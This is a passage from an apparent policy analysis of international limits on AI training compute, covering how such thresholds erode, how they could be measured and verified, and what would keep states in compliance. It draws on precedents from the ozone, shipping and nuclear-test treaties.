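A limit on a developer's spending would cover data, staff and experiments as well as the final training run, so developers could not escape it by moving work between stages. But it would loosen faster than a FLOP limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Because algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. A spending limit therefore loosens tenfold in 18 months, compared with 25 months for a FLOP limit. Companies could also hide spending through cheap state loans, subsidised electricity or chips bought by a partner. Spending is better suited to deciding which developers have duties, much as California uses revenue.

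A cap on a country's total stock of chips would limit training, research experiments and inference together, since all three use the same chips. A limit on training alone misses heavy computation during inference. But the cap would do little to restrain a single training run unless it was very low. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, that data centre could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in half an hour and one of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days.

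The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so a cap on the stock of chips would soon reduce ordinary uses of AI as well. China would probably object to a cap at current levels for the same reason it would object to a flat training limit. A stock cap makes more sense as a backstop to a training limit than as a replacement for one.

### Experiments with an unknown tipping point

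Unlike the driver in MIRI's fog, who decides alone, states have to brake together, and each would prefer the others to bear the burden. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on this problem, in which 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player received €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost about €15.

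Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which bound them, and then made their real choices. There were ten groups in each of four versions of the game:

- When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss.
- When they knew the number but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it.
- When the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none did.
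- When both were uncertain, none did.

Groups that didn't know the tipping point proposed buying more chips than groups that knew it, but bought fewer. In the third version, they proposed 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

Individual incentives explain the difference. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, adding a €1 chip saves you €15. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the risk of losing that €15 by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to you. With the €0.05 you earn from every chip, your return is €0.20, so you lose money by contributing even though the group of ten gains €2 in total.

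The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Let X be the loss, c the price of an expensive chip, b what each chip earns a player, and W the width of the range. An extra chip is worth buying if X ÷ W is at least c − b, so W can be at most:

X ÷ (c − b) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. Behaviour changed close to where the formula said it would:

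| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Later experiments used ten rounds, so that players could see and respond to what the others did. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found that 90 percent of groups paid in enough when they knew they needed $120. When the amount could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent reached $120. When a surprise announcement halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, the share rose to 70 percent, while a vaguer warning barely helped. With ten groups per version, the rise to 70 percent could have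 been due to chance.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up with 750 people in which some groups were told halfway through that they would need much more than they had expected. Even when the warning was precise, only 36 percent of groups reached the new average of 150 tokens, compared with 64 percent of groups that had known from the start that they needed exactly 150.

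Uncertainty about AI is far greater than in these games, since the thresholds in proposed bans alone differ by a factor of a thousand. The results suggest that fear of the tipping point will not be enough to keep states below a limit, and that governments may promise more than they deliver. A late warning, such as a serious accident, might come after they have already done too much training to turn back. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that treaties need their own penalties, such as trade restrictions. A penalty for exceeding the treaty's threshold would give states a known limit to stay below, even though the tipping point remains unknown.

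Cooperation on AI could be easier or harder than in the laboratory game. Players in the game stood to lose only €15. If the loss were €150, the formula implies that cooperation could withstand a range of 158 chips, so it should survive the widest uncertainty in the table. Leaders who truly believed that AI could destroy their countries might therefore cooperate without knowing where the tipping point is. An AI agreement would also have two main players instead of ten.

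The students in these experiments, however, all knew that the tipping point existed, while governments disagree about that. A state that cheats could also gain military and economic power over its rival, whereas a student who held back kept only a few euros. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to real ones. The experiments are good evidence about the direction of the effect, but they don't show how likely an AI agreement is to fail.

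### Changing the number without a new treaty

States normally change a treaty by an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed FLOP limit would loosen about elevenfold during a similar 26-month delay.

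The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals it already covers. Expert panels report on the science at least every four years. A proposal to cut a chemical further must reach the parties six months before they meet. The parties try to reach consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Six months after the official notice, the new figure normally binds every party, including those that voted against it. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed that requirement to a complete phase-out by 1996.

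Shipping conventions rely on tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the parties adopt a change to a technical annex and allow at least ten months for objections. The change takes effect six months after that deadline unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage. In 2008 the parties used this procedure to lower the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent in stages by 2020. A state that objects in time is not bound by the change. Such opt-outs are tolerable in shipping, but an AI limit would mean little if the United States or China opted out.

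| Procedure | Time to take effect | Loosening at 3 times a year | Loosening at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | At least 12 months from proposal | 3 times | 10 times |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance | At least 22 months from proposal | 7 times | 68 times |
| Kigali Amendment | 26 months from adoption | 11 times | 150 times |

The AI drafts are meant to allow faster changes. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, with as few states as possible needing to approve each change. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the national AI safety institutes. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally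 within three months. But Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for updating the number automatically.

Changing thresholds quickly reduces each state's control over its own obligations. Other countries that joined the MIRI agreement would have to accept limits chosen in Washington and Beijing. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide was not law that American courts could enforce. Adjustments to the protocol's schedule worked better because Congress had already told the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules whenever the schedule became stricter. An AI agreement would need similar legislation in advance, or each new threshold could have to wait for a vote in Congress.

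Norland and Sudland could agree when they sign to divide the training limit by three every year unless both governments decide otherwise, so that 10^24 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Legislators could then approve the whole schedule at once. If a new algorithm made the schedule too slow, a joint technical body could lower the limit further, but the cut would lapse after 90 days unless both governments confirmed it. Raising the limit would always need both governments' consent, since a mistake in that direction may be impossible to undo.

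Such a schedule could not run for long, because the cluster threshold would have to fall along with the training limit. Lowering the limit gives the parties a few years to slow the research that makes it less effective or to learn more about where the tipping point lies.

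## Where would an AI threshold be measured, and who would measure it?

Governments could measure an AI threshold at the chip factory, where the chips are installed, in the data centre, during the training run, or on the finished model. Checks on chips and buildings are the most practical today, but governments can learn little from them about how many FLOP a developer has used on one model. Treaties on oil pollution and nuclear tests involved similar choices, and in both cases how well the limit worked depended largely on where it was measured.

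### Oil discharges from ships

Tankers once washed out their tanks with sea water after unloading, filled some of them with ballast water for the return voyage, and pumped the oily mixture into the sea. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clings to the tanks, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995).

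MARPOL, the shipping treaty described in the previous section, limits the discharge itself in three ways:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, it must leave no visible trace of oil.
- Further out, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole return voyage, it may release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The average tanker in this example carries 100,000 tons, so the last limit allows it 6.7 tons of oil instead of 400. Full compliance would have almost ended the pollution. But enforcing the first two limits required aircraft or naval patrols to catch a ship in the act, and only the state where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre rule. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could detect a breach of the third limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had presumably dumped the oil on the way.

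MARPOL also requires equipment. Large tankers built before 1980 must have either separate tanks for ballast water or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. Those built from 1980 to 1982 must have the separate tanks, and later ones need both. Inspectors in any port can see whether a ship has the equipment, and the port's government can detain it if it doesn't.

The separate ballast tanks required by the equipment rule added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rule. Yet *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference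 to their design. Breaches of the equipment rule were easier to see and to punish, governments could use inspections they already carried out, and a ship with the right tanks had less opportunity to pollute.

The equipment rule is still an indirect measure, because an inspector who checks the tanks does not measure any oil. An AI agreement that counts chips would have the same weakness.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

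In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Experts thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor compliance with any of these three limits.

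Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from the strength of the seismic waves. The American formula had this form:

M = A + B log q + correction

Here M is the strength of the waves, q is the size of the explosion in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests of known size. Those tests took place mostly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size produces stronger waves there, and the Nevada formula overestimates its size. American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

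Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. US Air Force analysts soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 their scientific review panel agreed that the formula needed a correction for the rock, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that these claims were incorrect because they didn't properly account for the geology.

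The readings also had a random error of up to a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 percent of readings would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. American officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading as 150 kilotons or less, and that the error could just as easily make it look like 600.

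The treaty already called for the two countries to exchange the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have shown how large the correction should be. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because senators doubted the measurements. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

By then President Reagan had demanded a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the size of the explosion. In August and September 1988, each country let the other measure a test at its own site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was above the legal limit but within the method's stated error of 30 percent. The Soviet seismic method gave 140, the planned size. The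 US government declared that the test had complied, and the American negotiator said that neither side had a problem with it.

The experiments led to ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024*. The new protocol combined each country's own monitoring with data exchanges and provided for seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons.

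Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a pretext, because the officials who judged whether the limit could be verified also opposed a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they are not neutral. But a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would delay a ban. So better instruments alone might not have ended the dispute sooner.

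### Five places to measure AI

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development (R&D), and speculative. The table combines these ratings with what inspectors could learn at each measurement point.

| Measurement point | What inspectors observe | Who could do it | Secrets at risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
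| Chip factory | How many chips leave, and for whom | Host government or foreign inspectors | Production methods, customers | Monitoring of factories deployable now, full production controls near-term |
| Sale and location | Who owns each chip and where it is | Chip makers, a shared registry | Size and location of a country's computing, including military sites | Registry and software location checks near-term |
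| Data centre | Chips, electricity use, network traffic | Resident inspectors, electricity companies | Capacity and patterns of use | Inspections and rough power monitoring deployable now |
| Training run | FLOP, code and data | Meters on chips, inspectors who repeat part of the run | Parameters, algorithms, training data | R&D |
| Finished model | Results of tests | Regulators, AI safety institutes | Weaknesses and dangerous abilities | In use within some countries |

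### At the chip factory

Counting chips at the factory is practical because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number and track the chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even under a low threshold, and note that governments could stop production as a last resort.

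Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, but the inspections would also be politically difficult. Many of these factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States and China could not arrange the inspections alone. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so even deciding who should invite the inspectors could delay an agreement. China is also building its own chip industry, which it might be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Ansari estimates that this opportunity could end between about 2032 and 2036 as chipmaking becomes less concentrated.

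Factory records also come too late for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but perhaps a million are not.

### At the sale and location of chips

A registry would list the owner and location of every AI chip, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. A trusted server checks the location by sending the chip a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area.

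Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to locate chips, and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support it. Locating a chip to within 600 kilometres can show that it has probably left the country, but not which building it is in. Governments would be reluctant to register military chips, since a rival could use the list to learn how much computing power their armed forces have and where to find it.

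A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing, so under a FLOP limit inspectors would use the registry mainly to choose which data centres to visit.

### In the data centre

Many data centres are large enough for outsiders to find without the owner's help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s need. Smaller sites increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state may also be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

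Whether that matters depends on the threshold. At the speeds used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so satellites could give useful assurance that countries are keeping to a limit that high. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in three days. A government that wants the stricter limit therefore needs registries, informants and inspectors to find sites that satellites miss.

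Inspectors inside a known data centre can count the chips, and Ansari sees no technological obstacle to this. Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Electricity meters show how heavily the chips are being used but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool it, but researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate deception. Cloud companies' billing records are also available today, but Ansari considers them of little use for a treaty because it cannot depend on records that the inspected side keeps.

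Inspectors could also compare a site's total computation with the runs it declares. Suppose a data centre in Sudland with 100,000 H100s runs for 30 days at the usual useful speed:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

If a site's electricity use suggests that it performed 10^26 FLOP in a month, and its declared work adds up to only 8 × 10^25, inspectors should ask about the missing fifth. But a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would be only 1 percent of the month's total, and an estimate from electricity use is unlikely to be precise enough to reveal it. This method therefore suits a limit close to what the whole site can do. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors need to see individual runs.

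Data centres could also become a less useful place to measure. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The sceptic Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. The largest models still need far more chips than those start-ups used, but the objection will grow stronger if distributed training reaches that scale.

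### During the training run

The most direct way to measure computation would be with a meter on each chip. An H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counter for finding faults, and the owner's software can access it. A treaty meter would have to work even if the chip's owner wanted a false reading. Some designs put a second processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip to record the chip's FLOP and detect tampering.

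Ansari thinks the aim should be to detect tampering, rather than to make it impossible. A government with an advanced laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Hidden features added during design or manufacturing are a more serious threat because they could affect every chip. For this reason, American inspectors might distrust meters in Chinese chips, and Chinese officials might suspect that American meters collect more data than disclosed.

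The meters would also take years to develop and install. An estimate cited by Ansari allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a fixed FLOP limit would by then be 420 to 6,600 times looser.

Another method, proof of training, checks the developer's records. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and notes which data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat the training, starting from the earlier copy and using the recorded data. If the result is very close to the later copy, the record for that interval is probably true.

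Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and 5 percent of the records are false. If inspectors repeat 60 of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is about:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

That would take about 6 percent of the original run's computation. But the developer could leave a second run out of the records, so inspectors must also compare the records with the site's total computation.

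Repeating the training exposes the industry's most valuable secrets. One proposal is to repeat it on a small neutral cluster that both sides trust, so that inspectors can see the result but cannot take away the parameters or data. Ansari rates proof of training as needing R&D because nobody has yet shown that existing methods are both secure and efficient enough for the largest models.

### Before release

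Governments have the most practice with finished models. China requires companies to register and test their models, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), regulators keep revising this system without dramatically slowing innovation. Carnegie also argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing tests and safeguards. The two countries could exchange test methods without revealing their models, so they could start before agreeing on limits.

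Sharing results is more sensitive, because a report that a model can find a new way into computer networks could help its readers break in. Both sides would also need to know that the company releases the same model that was tested. A digital fingerprint of the model's parameters can show this, because any change to them changes the fingerprint.

Tests before release come too late to enforce a training limit, so they work better for a rule about which models may be sold or used.

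### Combining several layers

Every one of these measurements can fail, so most proposals combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to design six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- **Chip features** record what a chip does, but the inspecting country has to trust the supplier.
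- **Network taps** read the data that passes between chips. Technicians could add some versions to existing chips.
- **Physical sensors** measure quantities such as electricity use, which inspectors compare with the declared work.
- **Whistleblower programmes** protect and reward employees who report breaches.
- **Interviews** with staff may reveal inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence** can work without the other country's consent, but is hard to show to third parties.

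The last three layers could start with little preparation, and all have precedents. Their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Their plan covers thousands of chips in use for several months. Three thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in the MIRI ban. The plan therefore fits drafts with limits of 10^25 FLOP or more much better than the strictest ones.

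A report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes using devices on and beside chips, inspectors and whistleblowers. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, it differs from Baker and colleagues' plan mainly by adding inspections of chip factories, limits on how fast chips can exchange data, and official approval before training begins. Baker and colleagues include repeating declared work and intercepting communications, which the comparison does not list for Harack's group. The two plans could be combined, with Harack's factory inspections used to track new chips and Baker's repeated runs used to check what those chips do. Across the eight proposals they compared, Koopmanschap and Barten found less on detecting hidden chips than on monitoring known ones, although detecting hidden chips is likely to become impossible first as thresholds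 fall.

The value of extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a breach and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4^3). But a ministry that controlled the staff, the meters and the records could defeat all three at once.

Independent methods also make a measurement more precise. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining several seismic methods that are equally uncertain. If each has an uncertainty factor K and there are Z of them, the combined factor is:

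F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. For three FLOP estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would be about 1.26. The formula assumes random errors, so it would not have corrected the mistake about the Soviet rock if every method had shared it.

### Who takes the reading, and whose reading counts?

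The simplest arrangement is for each government to measure its own companies and exchange the figures. This protects secrets best but gives the other side little reason to believe the result, because, unlike Mexico on the Colorado, it can't take its own sample. Ansari notes that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on the compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical check. If two governments' estimates conflict, each acts on its own estimate. The test-ban treaty reduced this problem through an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year were acceptable. That allowed for error near the limit but could not settle accusations of much larger tests.

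In a joint inspection, both sides examine the same records together. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would let the United States and China each verify compliance independently. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and can question them. If their measurements differ, the two teams can repeat them together, for instance by rerunning the disputed part of the training on the neutral cluster. This should settle most honest disagreements, but with only two parties, neither can outvote the other if they still disagree.

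An international inspectorate would produce one official reading. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material through accounts, inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can vote that a country has broken its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council. This gives disputes a set procedure for reaching a decision, though the decision is partly political. The IAEA cannot shut down a plant itself, and a referral would have little effect on the United States or China because each can veto Council action.

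An inspectorate would help smaller countries most, because few of them have satellites or large intelligence services. But the IAEA system took decades to build, and chips give off no radiation to detect. The Trump administration's opposition to "global governance" is a more immediate obstacle. Joint inspection is a more realistic start for Washington and Beijing, and an inspectorate could later check the countries that join them. As Ansari points out, nuclear arms control also began with agreements between the two leading powers.

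Whichever arrangement they choose, the governments should test their instruments before they ratify the agreement. Norland and Sudland could each train a harmless model with 10^23 FLOP while both teams measured it. Each run would take about three days on 1,000 H100s. If Sudland's method gave 1.3 × 10^23 for both runs, the teams would know to divide its readings by 1.3. They would have to repeat the exercise for each main type of chip, as the test-ban treaty called for data from each kind of rock.

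## What would make states keep to the threshold?

A government thinking of exceeding the threshold will weigh what it could gain against what it would lose if other states found out. Good measurement makes discovery more likely, but that deters a government only if discovery would lead to a loss.

### When cheating pays

A state has reason to comply when:

p × L > G

Cheating leaves a state worse off on average when pL > G, where p is the chance that other states detect a breach, L is what the state then loses, and G is what it gains by cheating. Suppose Sudland could gain $10 billion from a secret training run above the threshold, and inspectors have a 40 percent chance of detecting it. The loss must then exceed 10 ÷ 0.4 = $25 billion. If better inspections raise the chance to 80 percent, the loss only has to exceed $12.5 billion.

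Sudland also has to believe that the loss will follow. If it thinks Norland would impose the penalty only half the time, the penalty must be twice as large. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites Fred Iklé's classic article "After Detection – What?" for the point that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

False accusations weaken the deterrent, because compliance then no longer protects a state from the penalty. If f is the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state, the condition becomes:

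(p − f) × L > G

With a 40 percent chance of detection and a 10 percent chance of a false accusation, the loss has to exceed $10 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $33 billion, instead of the $25 billion that applies without false accusations.

States that deal with each other for years can punish a breach by ceasing to cooperate. Suppose the agreement is worth $3 billion a year to Sudland, and Sudland values each future year's benefit 5 percent less than the previous year's. If Norland is certain to detect a breach within a year, suspending the agreement for four years costs Sudland about $10.6 billion, slightly more than it gained from the breach. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, the suspension has to last 12 years for Sudland's expected loss to exceed its gain. A breach may also make other governments less willing to sign agreements with Sudland. Downs and Jones describe this concern for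 reputation as central to the standard theory of why states keep agreements that no higher authority enforces.

The threat of suspension can support only modest commitments. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty, and even a permanent suspension supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

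Suspension fails altogether if one successful breach gives a lasting lead. Suppose the secret run would bring Sudland $10 billion every year from then on. With the same discount, that is worth $200 billion today, while losing the agreement for ever would cost Sudland at most $57 billion. Norland therefore has to stop the run before it succeeds. If s is the chance of stopping it in time, and Sudland suffers the loss only in that case, the condition for compliance is:

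s × L > (1 − s) × G

| Chance of stopping the run in time | Loss needed to deter a gain of $200 billion |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | $300 billion |
| 80 percent | $50 billion |
| 95 percent | $10.5 billion |

In the earlier example, doubling the chance of detection halved the necessary penalty. In this one, doubling the chance of stopping the run cuts the necessary penalty to a sixth, so early warning is worth more than a heavier punishment.

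The time available to respond to a breach depends on the size of the training run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s take three days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 290 days to reach 10^26. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A run slightly over the limit could finish before the explanation was due, but one large enough to give a decisive lead would probably take longer.

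How much a government expects to gain from cheating also depends on what its leaders believe. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory because they expect superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agrees needs little deterrence, but the agreement must also deter governments that expect to control superintelligence and gain a great deal from it.

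### Do states break treaties deliberately?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think that this kind of calculation explains few breaches. They assume that states generally tend to comply, since governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials feel bound by the law, and reconsidering every commitment would take up too much of a ministry's time. When a state does fall short, they look for three causes:

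- The wording is unclear, so each side can defend its own reading.
- The state lacks the money, staff or control over its companies to do what it promised.
- The required changes take longer than the treaty allowed.

Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work. They prefer to clarify the rules, and would accept some breaches as long as the treaty still serves its purpose. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, so they are assuming, not showing, that states tend to comply.

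Some breaches of an AI agreement would fit this account. Governments could honestly disagree about which training runs to count together, and a small state might have no engineers who can inspect a data centre. Clearer definitions and technical help would do more than sanctions to solve these problems.

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but they offer a different explanation, that governments may sign only treaties that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member whose district's orchestras now rehearse much less. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as the change it requires compared with what states would have done anyway,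 and they expect deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement.

Their evidence comes from arms control and trade. SALT II, the American-Soviet missile agreement of 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. World trade rules gained stronger enforcement when they became more demanding. Under the old rules, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

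The Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model for their ban, required a great deal of states and had no such enforcement. According to Downs and colleagues, two American aircraft carriers were almost 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than announced, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Unclear wording explains some of the breaches, but not false reports of a ship's size.

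Some deep agreements have worked without strong penalties. The START treaty of 1991 cut American and Soviet missiles and bombers by about 30 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible, but it shows how much their theory depends on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty. The three causes of noncompliance that Chayes and Chayes suggest also have exceptions. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and allowed enough time, and parties with greater political capacity were no better at complying with it.

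A duty to report training runs that companies already announce would require little change from states, and they might comply even without a penalty for breaking it. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would require a great deal of change, so years of perfect reporting would reveal little about whether states would obey the ban.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can be cited in support of both views. Its procedure for breaches follows the approach Chayes and Chayes recommend. A committee of ten parties examines each case, and a state may report itself. The parties can respond with help, a warning or the suspension of rights under the treaty. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the 1996 deadline, the other parties offered money tied to progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Donor governments then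 paid to close the factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. Russia's problem was mostly a lack of capacity, although the parties used pressure as well as help.

The protocol is much harsher on states that stay outside. From 1990 parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They later restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the limits anyway. As more states joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, so staying out became more expensive. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

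Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol asked for much. They cite a calculation by Scott Barrett, the economist behind the tipping-point experiments, suggesting that it achieved little more than countries would have done separately, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. But they were writing in 1996, when the evidence covered only the early cuts. By then the parties had replaced the original 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. Barrett later gave the trade restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success.

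The procedure faced a more serious breach after 2012, when emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise. Scientists detected the rise in air samples and reported it in 2018. A year later they traced about half of it to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell without any sanctions. This supports Chayes and Chayes, since the main problem was a government's control over its own companies. However, discovery took about five years. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

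Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned products, so obeying the protocol cost them less than they had feared. No comparable substitute exists for a more capable AI model, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, is closer to an AI limit because it restricted something with great military value. Its main limits were:

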